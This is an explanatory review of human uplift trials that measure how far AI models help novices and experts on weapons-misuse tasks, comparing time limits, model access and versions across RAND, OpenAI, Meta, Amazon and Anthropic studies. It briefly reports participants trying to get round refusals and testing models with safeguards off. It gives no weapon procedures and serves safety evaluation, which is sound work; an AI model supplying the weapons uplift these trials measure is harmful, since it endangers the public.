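# Time limits and model access in human uplift trials for weapons misuse

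## What an uplift trial measures and which limits it sets

A human uplift trial is an experiment that measures how much an AI model improves people's performance on a task. Researchers give one group a model and the internet, give another group the internet alone, and compare their results. The design comes from medicine, and researchers have applied it to AI in programming, legal work and customer service. In work on weapons misuse, the tasks stand in for parts of building a biological weapon or carrying out a cyber attack. Participants might write an attack plan, answer hard questions about virology or carry out harmless laboratory procedures that require similar skills.

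These trials estimate uplift, which is how much better people do on a task with an AI model than with other public resources alone. Uplift can be zero or negative if the model's mistakes hurt people's performance at least as much as its help improves it. Not everyone uses the word this way. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) contrasts a broad definition from the research institute RAND, which covers any gain in human performance from AI, with the British AI Safety Institute's narrower focus on harmful tasks. OpenAI has used the term for differences between one model and the next, measured without human participants.

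### Why developers and governments want them

Large AI developers have published safety frameworks that tie the release of a model to thresholds of dangerous capability. Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues (2026) compared several of these frameworks in *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (CBRN stands for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear). They read the thresholds as depending largely on whether a model gives non-experts material help towards a weapon, beyond what public tools provide. An uplift trial measures that help directly, and the result can change a developer's decision. Anthropic's trials contributed to its choice of stricter protections for Claude Opus 4, according to Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*.

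Laws so far cover evaluation in general. *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance* (Paskov, Wei and colleagues, 2026) cites the EU AI Act, which requires evaluations of frontier models, and laws in New York and California that require public reporting of safety evaluations. The paper also draws on interviews with 16 people who had run uplift studies. The interviews covered 16 studies, seven of which dealt with worst-case misuse. Three of the 16 studies will probably never be published, for commercial or security reasons, so the published trials are only part of the evidence that developers and governments hold.

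Researchers can assess a model more cheaply with a benchmark, a fixed set of questions that they put to the model alone. A high score shows that the model can answer well-made questions, but not whether a novice would think to ask them, notice a wrong answer or manage to act on a right one. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, add that the usual biology benchmarks consist of short tasks in expert vocabulary and do not test hands-on skill. A benchmark also has no control group, so a model can score well on questions that a patient person could have answered with a search engine.

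A benchmark score can understate or overstate what people achieve with a model. A person can question several models for hours and check one against another, which a single benchmark query does not capture. But in the trial by Zhang and colleagues, models working alone often outscored the novices using them.

### The two groups

In an uplift trial, the control group has only the internet, and the model group has the internet plus the model. Random assignment makes the groups alike on average at the start, so a difference at the end that is larger than chance would produce is evidence of the model's effect. Peppin, Reuel and colleagues (2024), in *The Reality of AI and Biorisk*, use the term "marginal risk" for the risk that a model adds to what existing tools already allow. They fault a 2023 classroom exercise, in which students used chatbots to explore how to plan a biological attack, because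 no group worked with the internet alone.

Keeping the control group away from AI has become harder. Search engines now mix AI answers into their results, and participants can open a commercial chatbot at home, as McCaslin and colleagues (2025) warn in *STREAM (ChemBio)*, a standard for reporting such evaluations. If the model helps, this leakage makes uplift look smaller than it is. Hong and colleagues blocked AI tools on the control group's devices and on the network, but 4 of the group's 76 members still reported occasional use. Zhang and colleagues told control participants to use a search setting without AI summaries, but could not rule out that some went elsewhere.

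Many of the trials recruit novices, people with little or no training in the field, because the main worry is that a model could help people do dangerous work they could not otherwise do. Others recruit experts, who have advanced training. Researchers set the cutoff separately for each trial. Hong and colleagues accepted people with up to two weeks of hands-on experience in the relevant laboratory methods. For every domain except nuclear, Gupta and colleagues required participants to have taken at least one college-level course in a related subject but excluded anyone who had completed a degree in it.

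### How trials express a result

Suppose that a trial has 100 people in each group, and that 10 succeed in the control group and 20 in the model group. There are three common ways to state the difference:

- The percentage-point difference is the success rate in the model group minus the rate in the control group: 20% − 10% = 10 points.
- The risk ratio is the first rate divided by the second: 20% ÷ 10% = 2.
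- The odds ratio makes the same comparison with odds, meaning successes divided by failures: (20 ÷ 80) ÷ (10 ÷ 90) = 2.25.

The odds ratio exceeds the risk ratio whenever the model helps, and the gap widens as success becomes common. If 50 of 100 people succeed without the model and 80 of 100 succeed with it, the risk ratio is 1.6 and the odds ratio is 4. The two are easy to confuse. The headline figure in Zhang and colleagues, that novices with models were 4.16 times more accurate, is an odds ratio. The accuracy rates, about 5% without models and a little over 17% with them, give a risk ratio of roughly 3.5.

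Ratios also don't show the starting level. Success rates of one in 1,000 and two in 1,000 give a risk ratio of 2, as in the example above, but the difference between them is a tenth of a percentage point. The difference is more useful for estimating how many more people could do something dangerous.

Each of these figures comes with a confidence interval, a range that shows how far chance could have moved the result. A 95% interval is calculated by a method whose ranges contain the true value in 95% of repeated trials. For the invented trial, the usual approximation gives a risk ratio of 2 with an interval from 0.99 to 4.05, so the data are just compatible with no effect and also with a fourfold one. Ten times as many participants with the same success rates would narrow the interval to between 1.60 and 2.50. The width depends on the number of successes as well as the number of participants.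 Only nine of the 153 participants in the trial by Hong and colleagues completed the main sequence of tasks, and the interval for that risk ratio ran from 0.24 to 2.62. A finding of "no significant difference" with an interval that wide does not exclude a doubling of the success rate.

### Time, access and model version

Every trial fixes the conditions under which people work. Three of those conditions bear on how far its result applies to a real attacker.

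The time allowed in a trial is the number of working hours each participant gets, which is easy to confuse with the calendar period over which those hours are spread. The trial by Hong and colleagues ran for eight weeks, but its 39 four-hour sessions came to 156 hours, or about four weeks of full-time work. The time for a single task can be even shorter, and one of the five tasks in that trial opened only at session 23. In the trial by Zhang and colleagues, ten of the participants worked over two months, but each task had its own time limit, which ranged from 1.5 to 13 hours. The calendar period also matters for laboratory work, where some steps take days however many hours a person works.

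Gupta and colleagues gave people six hours to write an attack plan. Because a real adversary might have weeks or months, they told the expert graders not to mark down a plan for bare bullet points where the writer could probably have supplied the detail. This is a sensible correction for hurried writing, but it doesn't correct for a crucial step that a writer missed and would have found in the second week. One of the groups also came back for a second day of four hours, this time with the model, to revise its plans. No group came back without the model, so any change between the two days could be due to the model, the extra four hours, or both.

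An access limit is any restriction on use of the model. Some limits cap the number of queries. Zhang and colleagues let participants use most models freely but advised them to make no more than one request an hour to Gemini Deep Research, a tool that searches the web and writes long reports. Other limits restrict when participants can use models, or which ones. Hong and colleagues provided models only during sessions and forbade both groups to study the tasks at home. They also blocked models from all but three companies and did not include AI systems built specially for biology. Removing a limit does not by itself produce heavy use. Participants in Hong and colleagues' trial could use the models freely during sessions, but their use over the eight weeks ranged from almost nothing to 1.4 million tokens (a token is a fragment of text, usually shorter than a word).

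Model version means the exact model given to participants, including which tools it had and whether its safeguards were on. Safeguards are the refusals that developers train into a model and the separate filters that block dangerous requests. The filters were off in Hong and colleagues' trial, whereas safeguards were in place in Zhang and colleagues' trial. Romero-Severson and colleagues (2025) caution in *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* that even a new user interface could raise or lower uplift.

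Researchers must also decide whether to keep the same model version throughout the trial. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* recommends doing so, so that participants assigned the same treatment receive the same model. However, that model becomes outdated as the trial runs. Hong and colleagues instead added new models as companies released them, GPT-5 on day 28 and Claude Opus 4.1 on day 35 of 39. Their result is therefore an average over a changing set of models.

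The table gives these conditions for three trials that used different kinds of task.

| Trial | Year | Participants | Time allowed | Models | Type of task |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gupta and colleagues | 2026 | 527 novices | 6 hours; one group had 4 more on a second day | One pre-release model | Written attack plans |
| Zhang and colleagues | 2026 | 57 novices | 1.5 to 13 hours per task | Several, including o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 3.7 Sonnet; Claude Opus 4 added midway | Computer-based biology |
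| Hong and colleagues | 2026 | 153 novices | 39 sessions of 4 hours over 8 weeks | Models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI; two added during the trial | Laboratory work |

Earlier trials include two from 2024, one by RAND with 45 participants and one by OpenAI with 100, and the laboratory pilot by Romero-Severson and colleagues, with ten. Two published overviews, by Peppin and colleagues and by Gupta and colleagues, tabulate the samples, models and findings of such studies, but neither has a column for hours worked. A reader who relied on them could easily attribute a difference between two trials to the model when it came from the time participants had.

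### One setting, and the setting that matters

A trial estimates uplift for a single combination of time, access and model version. But the risk comes from attackers who may have months, who can use any number of models at any hour, and who may have a newer model or one without safeguards. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* describes a single study as "informative about a specific configuration, not as evidence about AI effects in general". Hong and colleagues likewise warn against reading their own result as an estimate of the worst case.

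The model version can change even between a trial and the release it informs. After the trial by Gupta and colleagues, the developer retrained the model and updated its filters before wider deployment, so the public received a different version from the one participants had used. The tested version also becomes outdated with time. *Evaluating AI Tutoring at the Speed of Innovation* (2026), which deals with trials in schools, describes how a result can remain sound for the version studied but become less and less informative about the version in use. Hong and colleagues finished their sessions in August 2025 and published in February 2026, by which time developers had released newer models.

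An attacker with more time than a trial allows would not necessarily get more uplift than the trial shows, because extra hours also help the control group. A success curve plots the share of a group that has succeeded by each point in time, and uplift at any moment is the gap between the two groups' curves.

If the 10 and 20 successes in the invented trial came after ten hours, the totals after a hundred hours might be 60 and 70. The difference would still be 10 points, but the risk ratio would have dropped from 2 to about 1.2. If both groups eventually reach 90, the model helped people succeed sooner but did not increase the final number who succeeded. A model that mainly saves people searching time would produce roughly this pattern. The time saved would still matter to an attacker in a hurry, or to police with limited time to find them.

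The opposite pattern is just as possible. Some tasks contain a step that hardly anyone gets past with a search engine, however long they try. On such a task, the totals might be 0 for the control group and 2 for the model group after ten hours, then 2 and 30 after a hundred, so a short trial would miss nearly all of the uplift. The published trials contain signs of both patterns. In the laboratory trial, over half of the control group eventually grew cells, and the model group did so about six days sooner on average. In the computer-based tasks of Zhang and colleagues, the control group's scores changed little over time, while the model group's scores rose on most of the benchmarks.

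A trial can also be too short to show any difference between the groups, because almost nobody in either group finishes the task. Based on pilot simulations, Hong and colleagues expected about 19% of the control group to complete the main sequence, but under 7% did. They suggest that future trials of such work may need larger pilots or longer periods.

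## Written attack-planning exercises lasting hours or weeks

The first studies of AI and weapons misuse asked people to plan an attack on paper. Experts can grade a written plan, and nobody has to handle dangerous material. These exercises have allowed from one to 80 hours per person, but researchers also changed the models, tasks and grading from one exercise to the next, so it is hard to isolate the effect of time on uplift.

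### From one hour to seven weeks

Soice, Rocha and colleagues (2023), in *Can large language models democratize access to dual-use biotechnology?*, described the classroom exercise that Peppin and colleagues later criticized for lacking a control group. Students at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology with no background in the life sciences worked for one hour in three groups of three or four. Each group used a single computer to question GPT-4, with a limit of 25 questions, and other chatbots such as GPT-3.5, Bing and Bard. The students then reported what they had found and how hard it had been to get answers.

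Soice and colleagues concluded that chatbots would give people without laboratory training much easier access to dangerous pathogens. They also acknowledged that no chatbot could yet take a non-expert through the whole process, especially in an hour, and the students had no time to ask for step-by-step help. Students could also use search engines on their own devices. The exercise had no control group, and a longer session would not have fixed that.

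RAND added a control group and allowed far more time. In *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks* (Mouton, Lucas and Guest, 2024), 45 researchers in 15 teams of three played attackers, with each team given one of four scenarios. Teams had seven calendar weeks and at most 80 hours of work per member. The main comparison covers 12 teams, of which four had only the internet, four had the internet and one model, and four had the internet and a different model. RAND did not name the two models, which dated from summer 2023. All 12 teams had relevant research experience, so the comparison did not test novices.

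Four biology experts scored each plan's biological feasibility and four security experts scored its operational feasibility, both on a scale from 1 (unworkable) to 9 (flawless). The overall score was the geometric mean of the two (the square root of their product), which penalises plans that are much weaker on one measure than the other. Scores of 5 and 1 give 2.2, whereas two scores of 3 give 3.

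Teams with a model averaged 3.30 and teams without one averaged 3.52, a difference of 0.22 points. If the models had no effect, a difference at least this large would occur about 64% of the time (p = 0.64). The published statistics imply a 95% confidence interval from about 1.2 points worse with a model to 0.8 points better. Mouton and colleagues estimate that they could have detected a difference of about one point, and that detecting one of 0.22 would have required ten times as many teams. Their result rules out a large benefit from those models under those conditions, but not a modest one.

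None of the teams, with or without a model, produced a plan that the experts rated satisfactory, despite having up to 80 hours per person.

A team's make-up seems to have mattered more than its access to a model. RAND ran three extra teams, all with a model. Two had operational experience but little knowledge of biology or language models, and they scored 2.12 and 1.25. The third was skilled at getting round safeguards and scored 5.24, the highest of all 15 teams, mainly because it read the academic literature carefully. That team also started and finished later than the others, and the graders didn't discuss its plan as a group, a step that lowered the other plans' scores by more than half a point on average. The 80 hours were a maximum, and team members differed in their deadlines and other commitments.

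### Refusals and model versions

When a model refuses a question, the participant loses time as well as information. RAND's teams reported that LLM A, one of the two models tested, refused many detailed questions, and most teams went back to searching the internet. One team said that LLM A "just saves time" and offered nothing beyond the published literature. LLM B answered more readily, but teams sometimes needed four or five attempts to get an answer, and they had to check the answers. One team using LLM B thought it might have slowed them down.

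Refusals make the null result from Mouton and colleagues hard to interpret. If a model mostly refuses, its users work under nearly the same conditions as the control group, and their scores should be similar whatever the model knows. More hours could help people get past refusals that yield to persistence, but would help little with other refusals. The study did not test a model without safeguards, so its data cannot show how much of the result came from refusals and how much from the limits of the models' knowledge.

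OpenAI's *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024) describes a trial with 50 biology experts, who had doctorates and laboratory experience, and 50 students who had taken at least one university biology course. Half of each group had only the internet. The other half also had GPT-4, and some of them had a version that did not refuse. Each person worked alone in a supervised session of up to five hours, answering five research questions, one for each stage of creating a biological threat.

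GPT-4 raised the experts' accuracy by 0.88 points on a 10-point scale and the students' by 0.25. It raised completeness by 0.82 points for the experts and 0.41 for the students. None of these differences was statistically significant after OpenAI corrected for the number of comparisons, although the difference in total accuracy would have been if tested alone. The correction lowers the risk of a false alarm but raises the risk of missing a real effect. OpenAI points out that a missed effect may be the more serious error when assessing whether a model is dangerous.

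The experts' model was a research version of GPT-4 that answered dangerous questions directly, while the students' was the standard version with its safeguards. The trial therefore can't show whether the experts' larger gain came from their expertise or from the model version. Comparisons within each group are still fair, because its members differed only in whether they had the model.

A keyword search found refusals in about 10% of the students' conversations and about 1% of the experts', and some students spent considerable time trying to get round the safeguards. The research version also gave longer lists and more numbers, and was more likely to cite sources, some of them invented. Neither version could browse the web or run data analysis. OpenAI says these tools could have made the model noticeably more useful.

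Time may be more than a minor issue in this trial, even though only two of the 100 participants failed to finish and the median participant took about three of the five hours. Access to GPT-4 did not make people faster. Participants who handed in an answer early had only decided that it was good enough, and there was room to improve, since hardly anyone scored 9 or 10 on four of the five questions. Someone whose plan had to work in reality would have had more reason to spend the remaining two hours, and the following week, checking it.

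Later in 2024, Meta's paper *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* reported a shorter team exercise. Teams of two had six hours to plan a biological or chemical attack, and Meta found no significant uplift. Each team had at most 12 person-hours, a twentieth of a RAND team's limit.

### One trial across four weapon domains

The largest of these exercises came from Amazon and the consultancy Nemesys Insights in 2026. Gupta and colleagues report 527 participants, although the group sizes they list add up to 531. Every participant was a novice by the study's definition and worked on a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear scenario. Each domain had three groups of 35 to 49 people. All three groups wrote a plan in six hours, but only one had access to the model during that time. One of the other two returned for a second day of four hours to revise its plan with the model.

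The 67 expert graders did not know which plans had involved the model, and facilitators removed remarks that would have revealed this. At least two technical and two operational experts graded each plan, and additional experts graded plans on which they disagreed widely. The technical experts scored the accuracy and completeness of each stage, and both kinds of expert estimated the probability that the plan would work.

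Gupta and colleagues set a strict rule for what they call material uplift. On at least one measure, the model had to pass two comparisons:

- **Writing from scratch:** plans written with the model on the first day against all plans written without it on that day.
- **Revising:** the revising group's second-day plans against the same people's first-day plans.

In both comparisons, the improvement had to be statistically significant and at least a tenth of the scale. Only the radiological domain met these criteria. The biological and nuclear domains showed no material uplift. In the chemical domain, revised plans improved on operational measures but showed no technical uplift. After Amazon added safeguards, the model no longer exceeded the same criteria in a repeat test.

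The quality of the model's instruction does not explain this pattern. Experts rated it as good as a specialist's or better in 69% of chemical cases, 68% of radiological cases and 19% of biological cases, yet only the radiological domain showed material uplift. Good instruction produces uplift only if people use it and could not have done as well with a search engine.

In a separate test, researchers assessed whether model-assisted plans were reliable enough to be dangerous. The result depends heavily on their threshold, which was the share of past plots that had delivered the weapon. That share was 26% (23 of 89) for biological plots and 7% (three of 42) for radiological plots. Experts gave radiological plans written or revised with the model an average 23% chance of delivering the weapon, well above the radiological threshold but below the biological one. The past plots also had no fixed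 time limit, whereas the study's participants had six or ten hours.

### What the second day can show

Nobody returned for a second day without the model, so comparing scores before and after revision mixes the model's effect with the effect of four more hours. Suppose a group's average score rises from 4 on the first day to 6 on the second. If it would have reached 5.5 without the model, the model added half a point and the extra time added 1.5. If it would have stayed at 4, the model added both points. The study cannot distinguish these cases, and Meta's cyber study has the same problem.

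The four extra hours for revision weaken the chemical finding much more than the radiological one. Material uplift required success in both comparisons, and everyone in the comparison from scratch had six hours. Extra time could have inflated the radiological result for revised plans, but it could not have produced the advantage in plans that people wrote with the model on the first day. In the chemical case, the model seemed to help people improve operational parts of their plans but not create them. A second look and four more hours would be expected to produce the same pattern.

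Gupta and colleagues also report average ratings for plans written with the model in six hours and for plans revised with it after ten hours. The table gives the experts' estimates of the probability that a plan would deliver the weapon or, in the nuclear domain, the nuclear material.

| Domain | Technical experts: 6-hour plans | Technical experts: 10-hour plans | Operational experts: 6-hour plans | Operational experts: 10-hour plans |
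|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical | 12% | 11% | 17% | 28% |
| Biological | 7% | 7% | 21% | 29% |
| Radiological | 28% | 17% | 21% | 28% |
| Nuclear | 8% | 9% | 14% | 14% |

Operational experts gave the ten-hour plans higher ratings in three of the four domains. Technical experts did not, and in the radiological domain they rated the ten-hour plans much lower. This comparison also doesn't isolate the effect of time, because the people with ten hours had the model for only the last four and began those four hours with a draft written without it. Perhaps they kept technical choices they would not have made if they had used the model from the start. The study offers no direct evidence for this, but the ratings show that a longer exercise need not produce a better plan, even with a model.

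### Grading a hurried plan

Longer sessions are expensive, and Gupta and colleagues instead tried to correct for haste with their grading rule on bare bullet points. The rule applied to the technical experts' completeness scores, and only plans that covered all or most of the steps benefited from it. A plan that left out a crucial step still lost marks.

Giving short answers the benefit of the doubt allows for hurried writing. It may also reduce an unfair advantage for the model group, because a language model can produce pages of text in seconds. OpenAI noticed that answers from people with GPT-4 were longer and contained more relevant detail, but it could not tell whether these people had found more information or had only written more down.

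The grader still has to guess what the writer knew. Two participants can write the same bullet point even if one could expand it into a page of correct instructions and the other copied it from a search result without understanding it. If copying without understanding is more common in the control group, the rule gives that group credit for knowledge it lacks and makes uplift look smaller than it is.

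The rule cannot correct for errors that a writer would have fixed with more time. Extra time can also add errors. One RAND team with LLM A misunderstood the biological side of its task, then spent its effort on an operational plan that depended on the mistake. It scored 4.50 for operational feasibility and 1.25 for biological feasibility, the lowest biological score of any team. A team with LLM B said that the more time it spent with the model, the more fact-checking it had to do.

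More time could raise uplift if participants used it to correct the model's mistakes, or lower uplift if the control group used it to catch up with the group that had model access.

The value of extra time also depends on how graders treat early mistakes. In OpenAI's trial, a participant who missed a basic step received no accuracy points for the more advanced steps after it. In Amazon's trial, Gupta and colleagues told their experts to grade each stage as if all the earlier ones had succeeded, and to consider the whole chain only in the overall ratings. An hour spent fixing an early mistake could therefore raise an accuracy score substantially in OpenAI's trial, but would improve only one of several stage scores in Amazon's.

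### The work that plans leave out

Peppin and colleagues object that exercises like these cover only an early part of what an attacker must do. Someone with a good plan still needs materials, equipment and laboratory skill, and must then make and release the agent. As of 2024, they knew of no empirical study linking better access to information with success at the later steps. They concluded that the chance of an attack could stay low even if models made planning easier.

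The people who ran the exercises largely accept that a plan alone is not enough to carry out an attack. Mouton and colleagues call planning necessary but not sufficient, and compare it to planning to win an Olympic medal. Detailed instructions were easier to find online than OpenAI had expected. Because biological terrorism has still been rare, OpenAI suspects that laboratory access and expertise are the more important obstacles.

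But a necessary step can still limit how many people succeed. Suppose 10% of would-be attackers can write a workable plan and 1% of those can also carry it out, so one in 1,000 succeeds. If a model raises the 10% to 20% and nothing else changes, the success rate doubles to two in 1,000. *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, a report from the AI policy research centre GovAI, combines the two steps in a similar way. In the scenario it uses to estimate risk, AI helps more science graduates make a pathogen and also design a worrying plan of attack.

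This reply is weak because it assumes that nothing else changes. People who can plan only with a model's help are probably less skilled in the laboratory than people who can plan alone, so fewer than 1% of them might carry the plan out. But a model might also help with the laboratory work, which would raise the figure. A planning exercise can't test either possibility. RAND's scores do suggest that planning is a real obstacle, because teams that included people with relevant experience had up to 80 hours each and none produced a satisfactory plan.

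### Comparing short exercises with long ones

The table sets the five exercises side by side.

| Exercise | Time allowed per person | Participants | Model | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soice and colleagues, 2023 | 1 hour | 3 groups of 3 or 4 students | GPT-4 (25 questions) and other chatbots | No control group |
| Mouton and colleagues, 2024 | Up to 80 hours over 7 weeks | 15 teams of 3 | Two unnamed models from 2023, with safeguards | 0.22 points lower on a 9-point scale; not significant |
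| OpenAI, 2024 | Up to 5 hours | 50 experts and 50 students, working alone | GPT-4, without refusals for experts only | 0.88 (experts) and 0.25 (students) points higher for accuracy on a 10-point scale; not significant |
| Meta, 2024 | 6 hours | Teams of 2 | Llama 3 | No significant uplift |
| Gupta and colleagues, 2026 | 6 hours; revising group 4 more | 527 novices | One pre-release model | Material uplift in the radiological domain only |

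A model's help may fade over a long exercise as the control group catches up. This would fit the difference between the RAND and OpenAI results, but the two studies differed in too many other ways to establish it. RAND's participants had more time, but they also worked in teams, used models that often refused, and wrote open-ended plans instead of answering set questions. OpenAI lists its shorter sessions as one possible reason for the difference, along with the research version of GPT-4, the larger sample, the scoring and the choice to test individuals.

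The results may not conflict. The interval for RAND's teams extends up to a gain of about 0.8 points, which is a tenth of the range of a 1-to-9 scale. OpenAI's experts gained 0.88 points, slightly under a tenth of the range of a 1-to-10 scale. The comparison is rough because the scales measure different things, but it means that RAND's data are just compatible with a benefit as large as the one OpenAI observed. Both figures are close to the tenth of a scale that Gupta and colleagues later chose as their minimum for material uplift.

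Differences between exercises of the same length are more informative, because time cannot explain them. In six-hour exercises, Meta found no significant uplift, while Gupta and colleagues found radiological uplift. Amazon's trial used the same time limit, model and grading rules in all four domains, but the results still varied. Whether uplift appears can therefore depend on the task alone, so comparing a short exercise on one task with a long exercise on another gives little evidence about the effect of time.

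RAND's null result applies to models from summer 2023, and Mouton and colleagues wrote that someone with more time, skill, resources or motivation might still benefit from an existing or future model. *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk* (Brent and McKelvey, 2025), also published by RAND, argues from examples that models can already guide motivated users towards a biological weapon. Examples can show what a model is able to supply, but they don't measure how much better people do with it than without it. They also can't show whether newer models, longer use or fewer refusals would have changed the 2024 result.

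Mouton and colleagues suggest shortening future exercises by starting participants with background information or a partial plan. This would save money and make the teams easier to compare, but it would also remove much of the research stage, where a model may save the most time. To isolate the effect of time, researchers would need to randomly assign people to short or long sessions, with or without the same model, and grade all the plans by the same standard. A cheaper method would be to save each person's plan every few hours and have experts grade every version without knowing when it was written. None of the five exercises used either method.

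## Trials repeated as models changed

The planning exercises by RAND, OpenAI, Meta and Amazon each tested the models available at one time. Anthropic has run new trials as it developed new Claude models, and reports them in system cards, which it publishes with major releases to describe a model's abilities and risks. Most of the trials in these cards had an internet-only control group, although Gupta and colleagues describe Anthropic's assessments as relying on expert judgement without control groups.

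Nearly all of them concern biology. A US government agency tests Claude for nuclear and radiological risks, and Anthropic does not publish the results.

### The 2025 weapons-acquisition trial

The system card for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 (2025) describes a trial in which groups of eight to ten people had up to two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. Anthropic recruited the participants, whom it calls novices, through two outside firms. The control group had basic internet resources. The model groups also had a version of Claude without safeguards, equipped with a web research tool and extended thinking (a setting in which the model reasons at length before answering). Participants could use any other software but received no advice on using the tools. The consultancy Deloitte graded the plans against a detailed rubric.

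The control group scored 25% on average, the Opus 4 group 63% and the Sonnet 4 group 42%. Anthropic reports these results as uplift of 2.53 times for Opus 4 and 1.70 times for Sonnet 4. Both figures are ratios of average scores, not risk ratios. Every participant made critical errors, so if Anthropic had counted only workable plans, all the groups would have scored zero.

The comparison between Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 is unusually direct, because both groups had the same task, amount of time and control group. The 21-point gap between them therefore comes from the model or from chance. However, the Sonnet 4 group used an earlier snapshot (a copy of the model saved during development), which Anthropic thought was probably less capable than the released version, so the gap between the released models may have been smaller.

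### Turning a score into a risk threshold

At the time, Anthropic's safety policy sorted its protections into AI Safety Levels. Level 3 applied to models that could significantly help people with basic technical training make and use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Anthropic concluded from its threat analysis that total uplift of five times or more would create significant additional risk, while uplift of 2.8 times or less would keep the risk acceptable.

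Opus 4's ratio of 2.53 was below the lower limit, but Anthropic judged it too close to that limit to rule out the need for Level 3 protections. The company called its decision to apply them "precautionary and provisional", as quoted in Epoch AI's *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*.

Caution was reasonable because the groups were small. Anthropic reports scores of 25% ± 13% and 63% ± 13%. If the ± figures are standard deviations and each group had nine people, a rough 95% confidence interval for the ratio runs from 1.8 to 3.6. If they are 95% intervals, the range for the ratio is wider. Both ranges include 2.8.

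No model could have reached the upper limit of five, because the control group scored 25% and a perfect score in the model group would have given a ratio of only four. Anthropic also set an alternative limit, "raw uplift" of at least 0.8, without defining the term. A model could have reached this limit if the term means the model group's score, but if it means the difference between the groups, the model group would have needed to score 105%.

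Using these limits meant treating a ratio of plan scores as if it were an increase in real-world danger. Anthropic acknowledged that written trials are much weaker proxies for a real attack, which also depends on access to materials, persistence and tacit knowledge (skill learned through practice that is hard to write down). It still applied a similar threshold, which it called conservative. It also said that it was unsure how uplift in an evaluation translates into real-world uplift, and that its best estimates came from a probabilistic model.

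Obstacles such as materials and laboratory skill may justify calling the threshold conservative, but an attacker's persistence does not. An attacker with six months could correct mistakes that participants left in after two days, with or without the model's help, so real uplift could be larger or smaller than the trial measured. Anthropic named persistence as a missing factor but did not adjust the threshold for it.

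### Virology experts and a longer deadline

Later in 2025, in the card for Claude Opus 4.5, Anthropic reported a harder trial for people with more training. Experts with doctorates wrote a step-by-step laboratory protocol for reconstructing a challenging virus. Deloitte designed the trial and its rubric, which included 18 possible critical failures. The trial informed a decision about Level 4, which concerned substantial help to state weapons programmes with moderate resources. Before it began, Anthropic decided to treat either of two results as an important signal of increasing capability: a score more than twice the control group's, or an average of fewer than 4.5 critical failures in the model group.

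Participants with Opus 4.5 scored 0.668 out of 1, 1.97 times the control group's score, and averaged 5.8 critical failures. In an earlier run, participants with Opus 4 scored 0.498, 1.82 times their own control group's score.

The Opus 4.5 groups had four days, while the Opus 4 groups had two. Anthropic attributes the later control group's higher score to the longer deadline, so it compared each model with the control group from its own trial. The published ratios imply control scores of about 0.27 with two days and 0.34 with four. Measured against the two-day control group, Opus 4.5 would have scored 2.4 times as high, above the limit of two. Anthropic was right not to make that comparison, since it would have attributed to the model any gain from the extra days. But the result was still very close to the limit, as the model group scored 0.668 and needed about 0.68, twice the control score,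 to reach it.

The effect of the longer deadline is uncertain. In the 2026 card for Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic says that all participants had 16 hours and that the Opus 4.5 groups could use them over four days. If the Opus 4 groups worked two eight-hour days, they also had 16 hours, and the longer deadline added only calendar time. People may write better protocols when they have more days to think them over. The two control groups also consisted of different people, and with groups this small, that alone could account for a difference of seven points.

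### The later virology trials

Anthropic repeated the virology exercise twice in 2026. In the Claude Opus 4.6 card, it reports a trial with a three-day deadline in which participants with the model scored 0.52 and averaged 6.6 critical failures, both worse than the results for the older Opus 4.5. In the same card, Anthropic gives the Opus 4.5 results as 0.61 and 5.6 critical failures, instead of the 0.668 and 5.8 in the Opus 4.5 card, without explaining the change.

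A second trial in the Opus 4.6 card also showed no significant difference between Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6. Twenty molecular biologists with doctorates had up to 20 hours over three days to design novel biological workflows, either with the internet alone or with Claude, web search and extended thinking. Participants with Claude scored about twice as high as those with the internet alone. The expert graders did not broadly agree that any single plan was highly creative or likely to succeed.

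Participants in the Mythos Preview trial had doctorates in biology but no background in biological weapons or defence, and they had 16 hours over three days. Twelve used Mythos Preview without safeguards, ten used Opus 4.6 and six had only the internet. The model had search and research tools. Protocols written with Mythos Preview averaged 4.3 critical failures, compared with 6.6 for those written with Opus 4.6. Because both groups had the same hours and deadline, this is better evidence that the model version affected results than any comparison across the earlier trials.

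Still, no participant produced a complete protocol, and all but two had at least four critical failures. To check whether participants were underusing the model, Anthropic also ran Mythos Preview five times as an agent, with more tools and no person involved. These runs averaged 4.0 critical failures, so neither the extra tools nor the absence of a person made much difference.

The average scores in this trial are reported as 0.64 with Mythos Preview and 0.37 for the control group, but Anthropic shows them only in a chart. *Section 2*, an unofficial summary of the card, gives 0.27 for the control group. The discrepancy may arise because the chart also includes the Opus 4.5 trial, which had its own control group. It matters because the Mythos Preview score is 1.7 times the control score if the control score is 0.37, and 2.4 times if it is 0.27.

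### Why the ratios do not form a trend line

The headline ratios for the strongest models fell from 2.53 for Opus 4 to 1.97 for Opus 4.5 and about 1.7 for Mythos Preview. Over the same trials, the task changed from planning how to acquire a weapon to writing a virology protocol, and the participants changed from novices to people with doctorates. The control scores also rose, which limits how large a ratio can be. The falling ratios therefore don't necessarily mean that Claude became less useful for this kind of work.

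If scores run from 0 to 1 and the control group scores *c*, the highest possible ratio of the model group's score to the control group's is 1 ÷ *c*, reached when the model group gets a perfect score. With a control score of 0.37, the limit is about 2.7. The same model-group score of 0.64 would give a ratio of 12.8 if the control group scored 0.05, but 1.7 if it scored 0.37.

For each trial, the table gives this limit and what share of the gap between the control score and a perfect score the model group closed. The control scores for the Opus 4 and Opus 4.5 virology trials are calculated from the published scores and ratios.

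| Model and task | Time allowed | Control score | Model group's score | Ratio | Largest possible ratio | Gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4, weapons acquisition | Up to 2 days | 0.25 | 0.42 | 1.70 | 4.0 | 23% |
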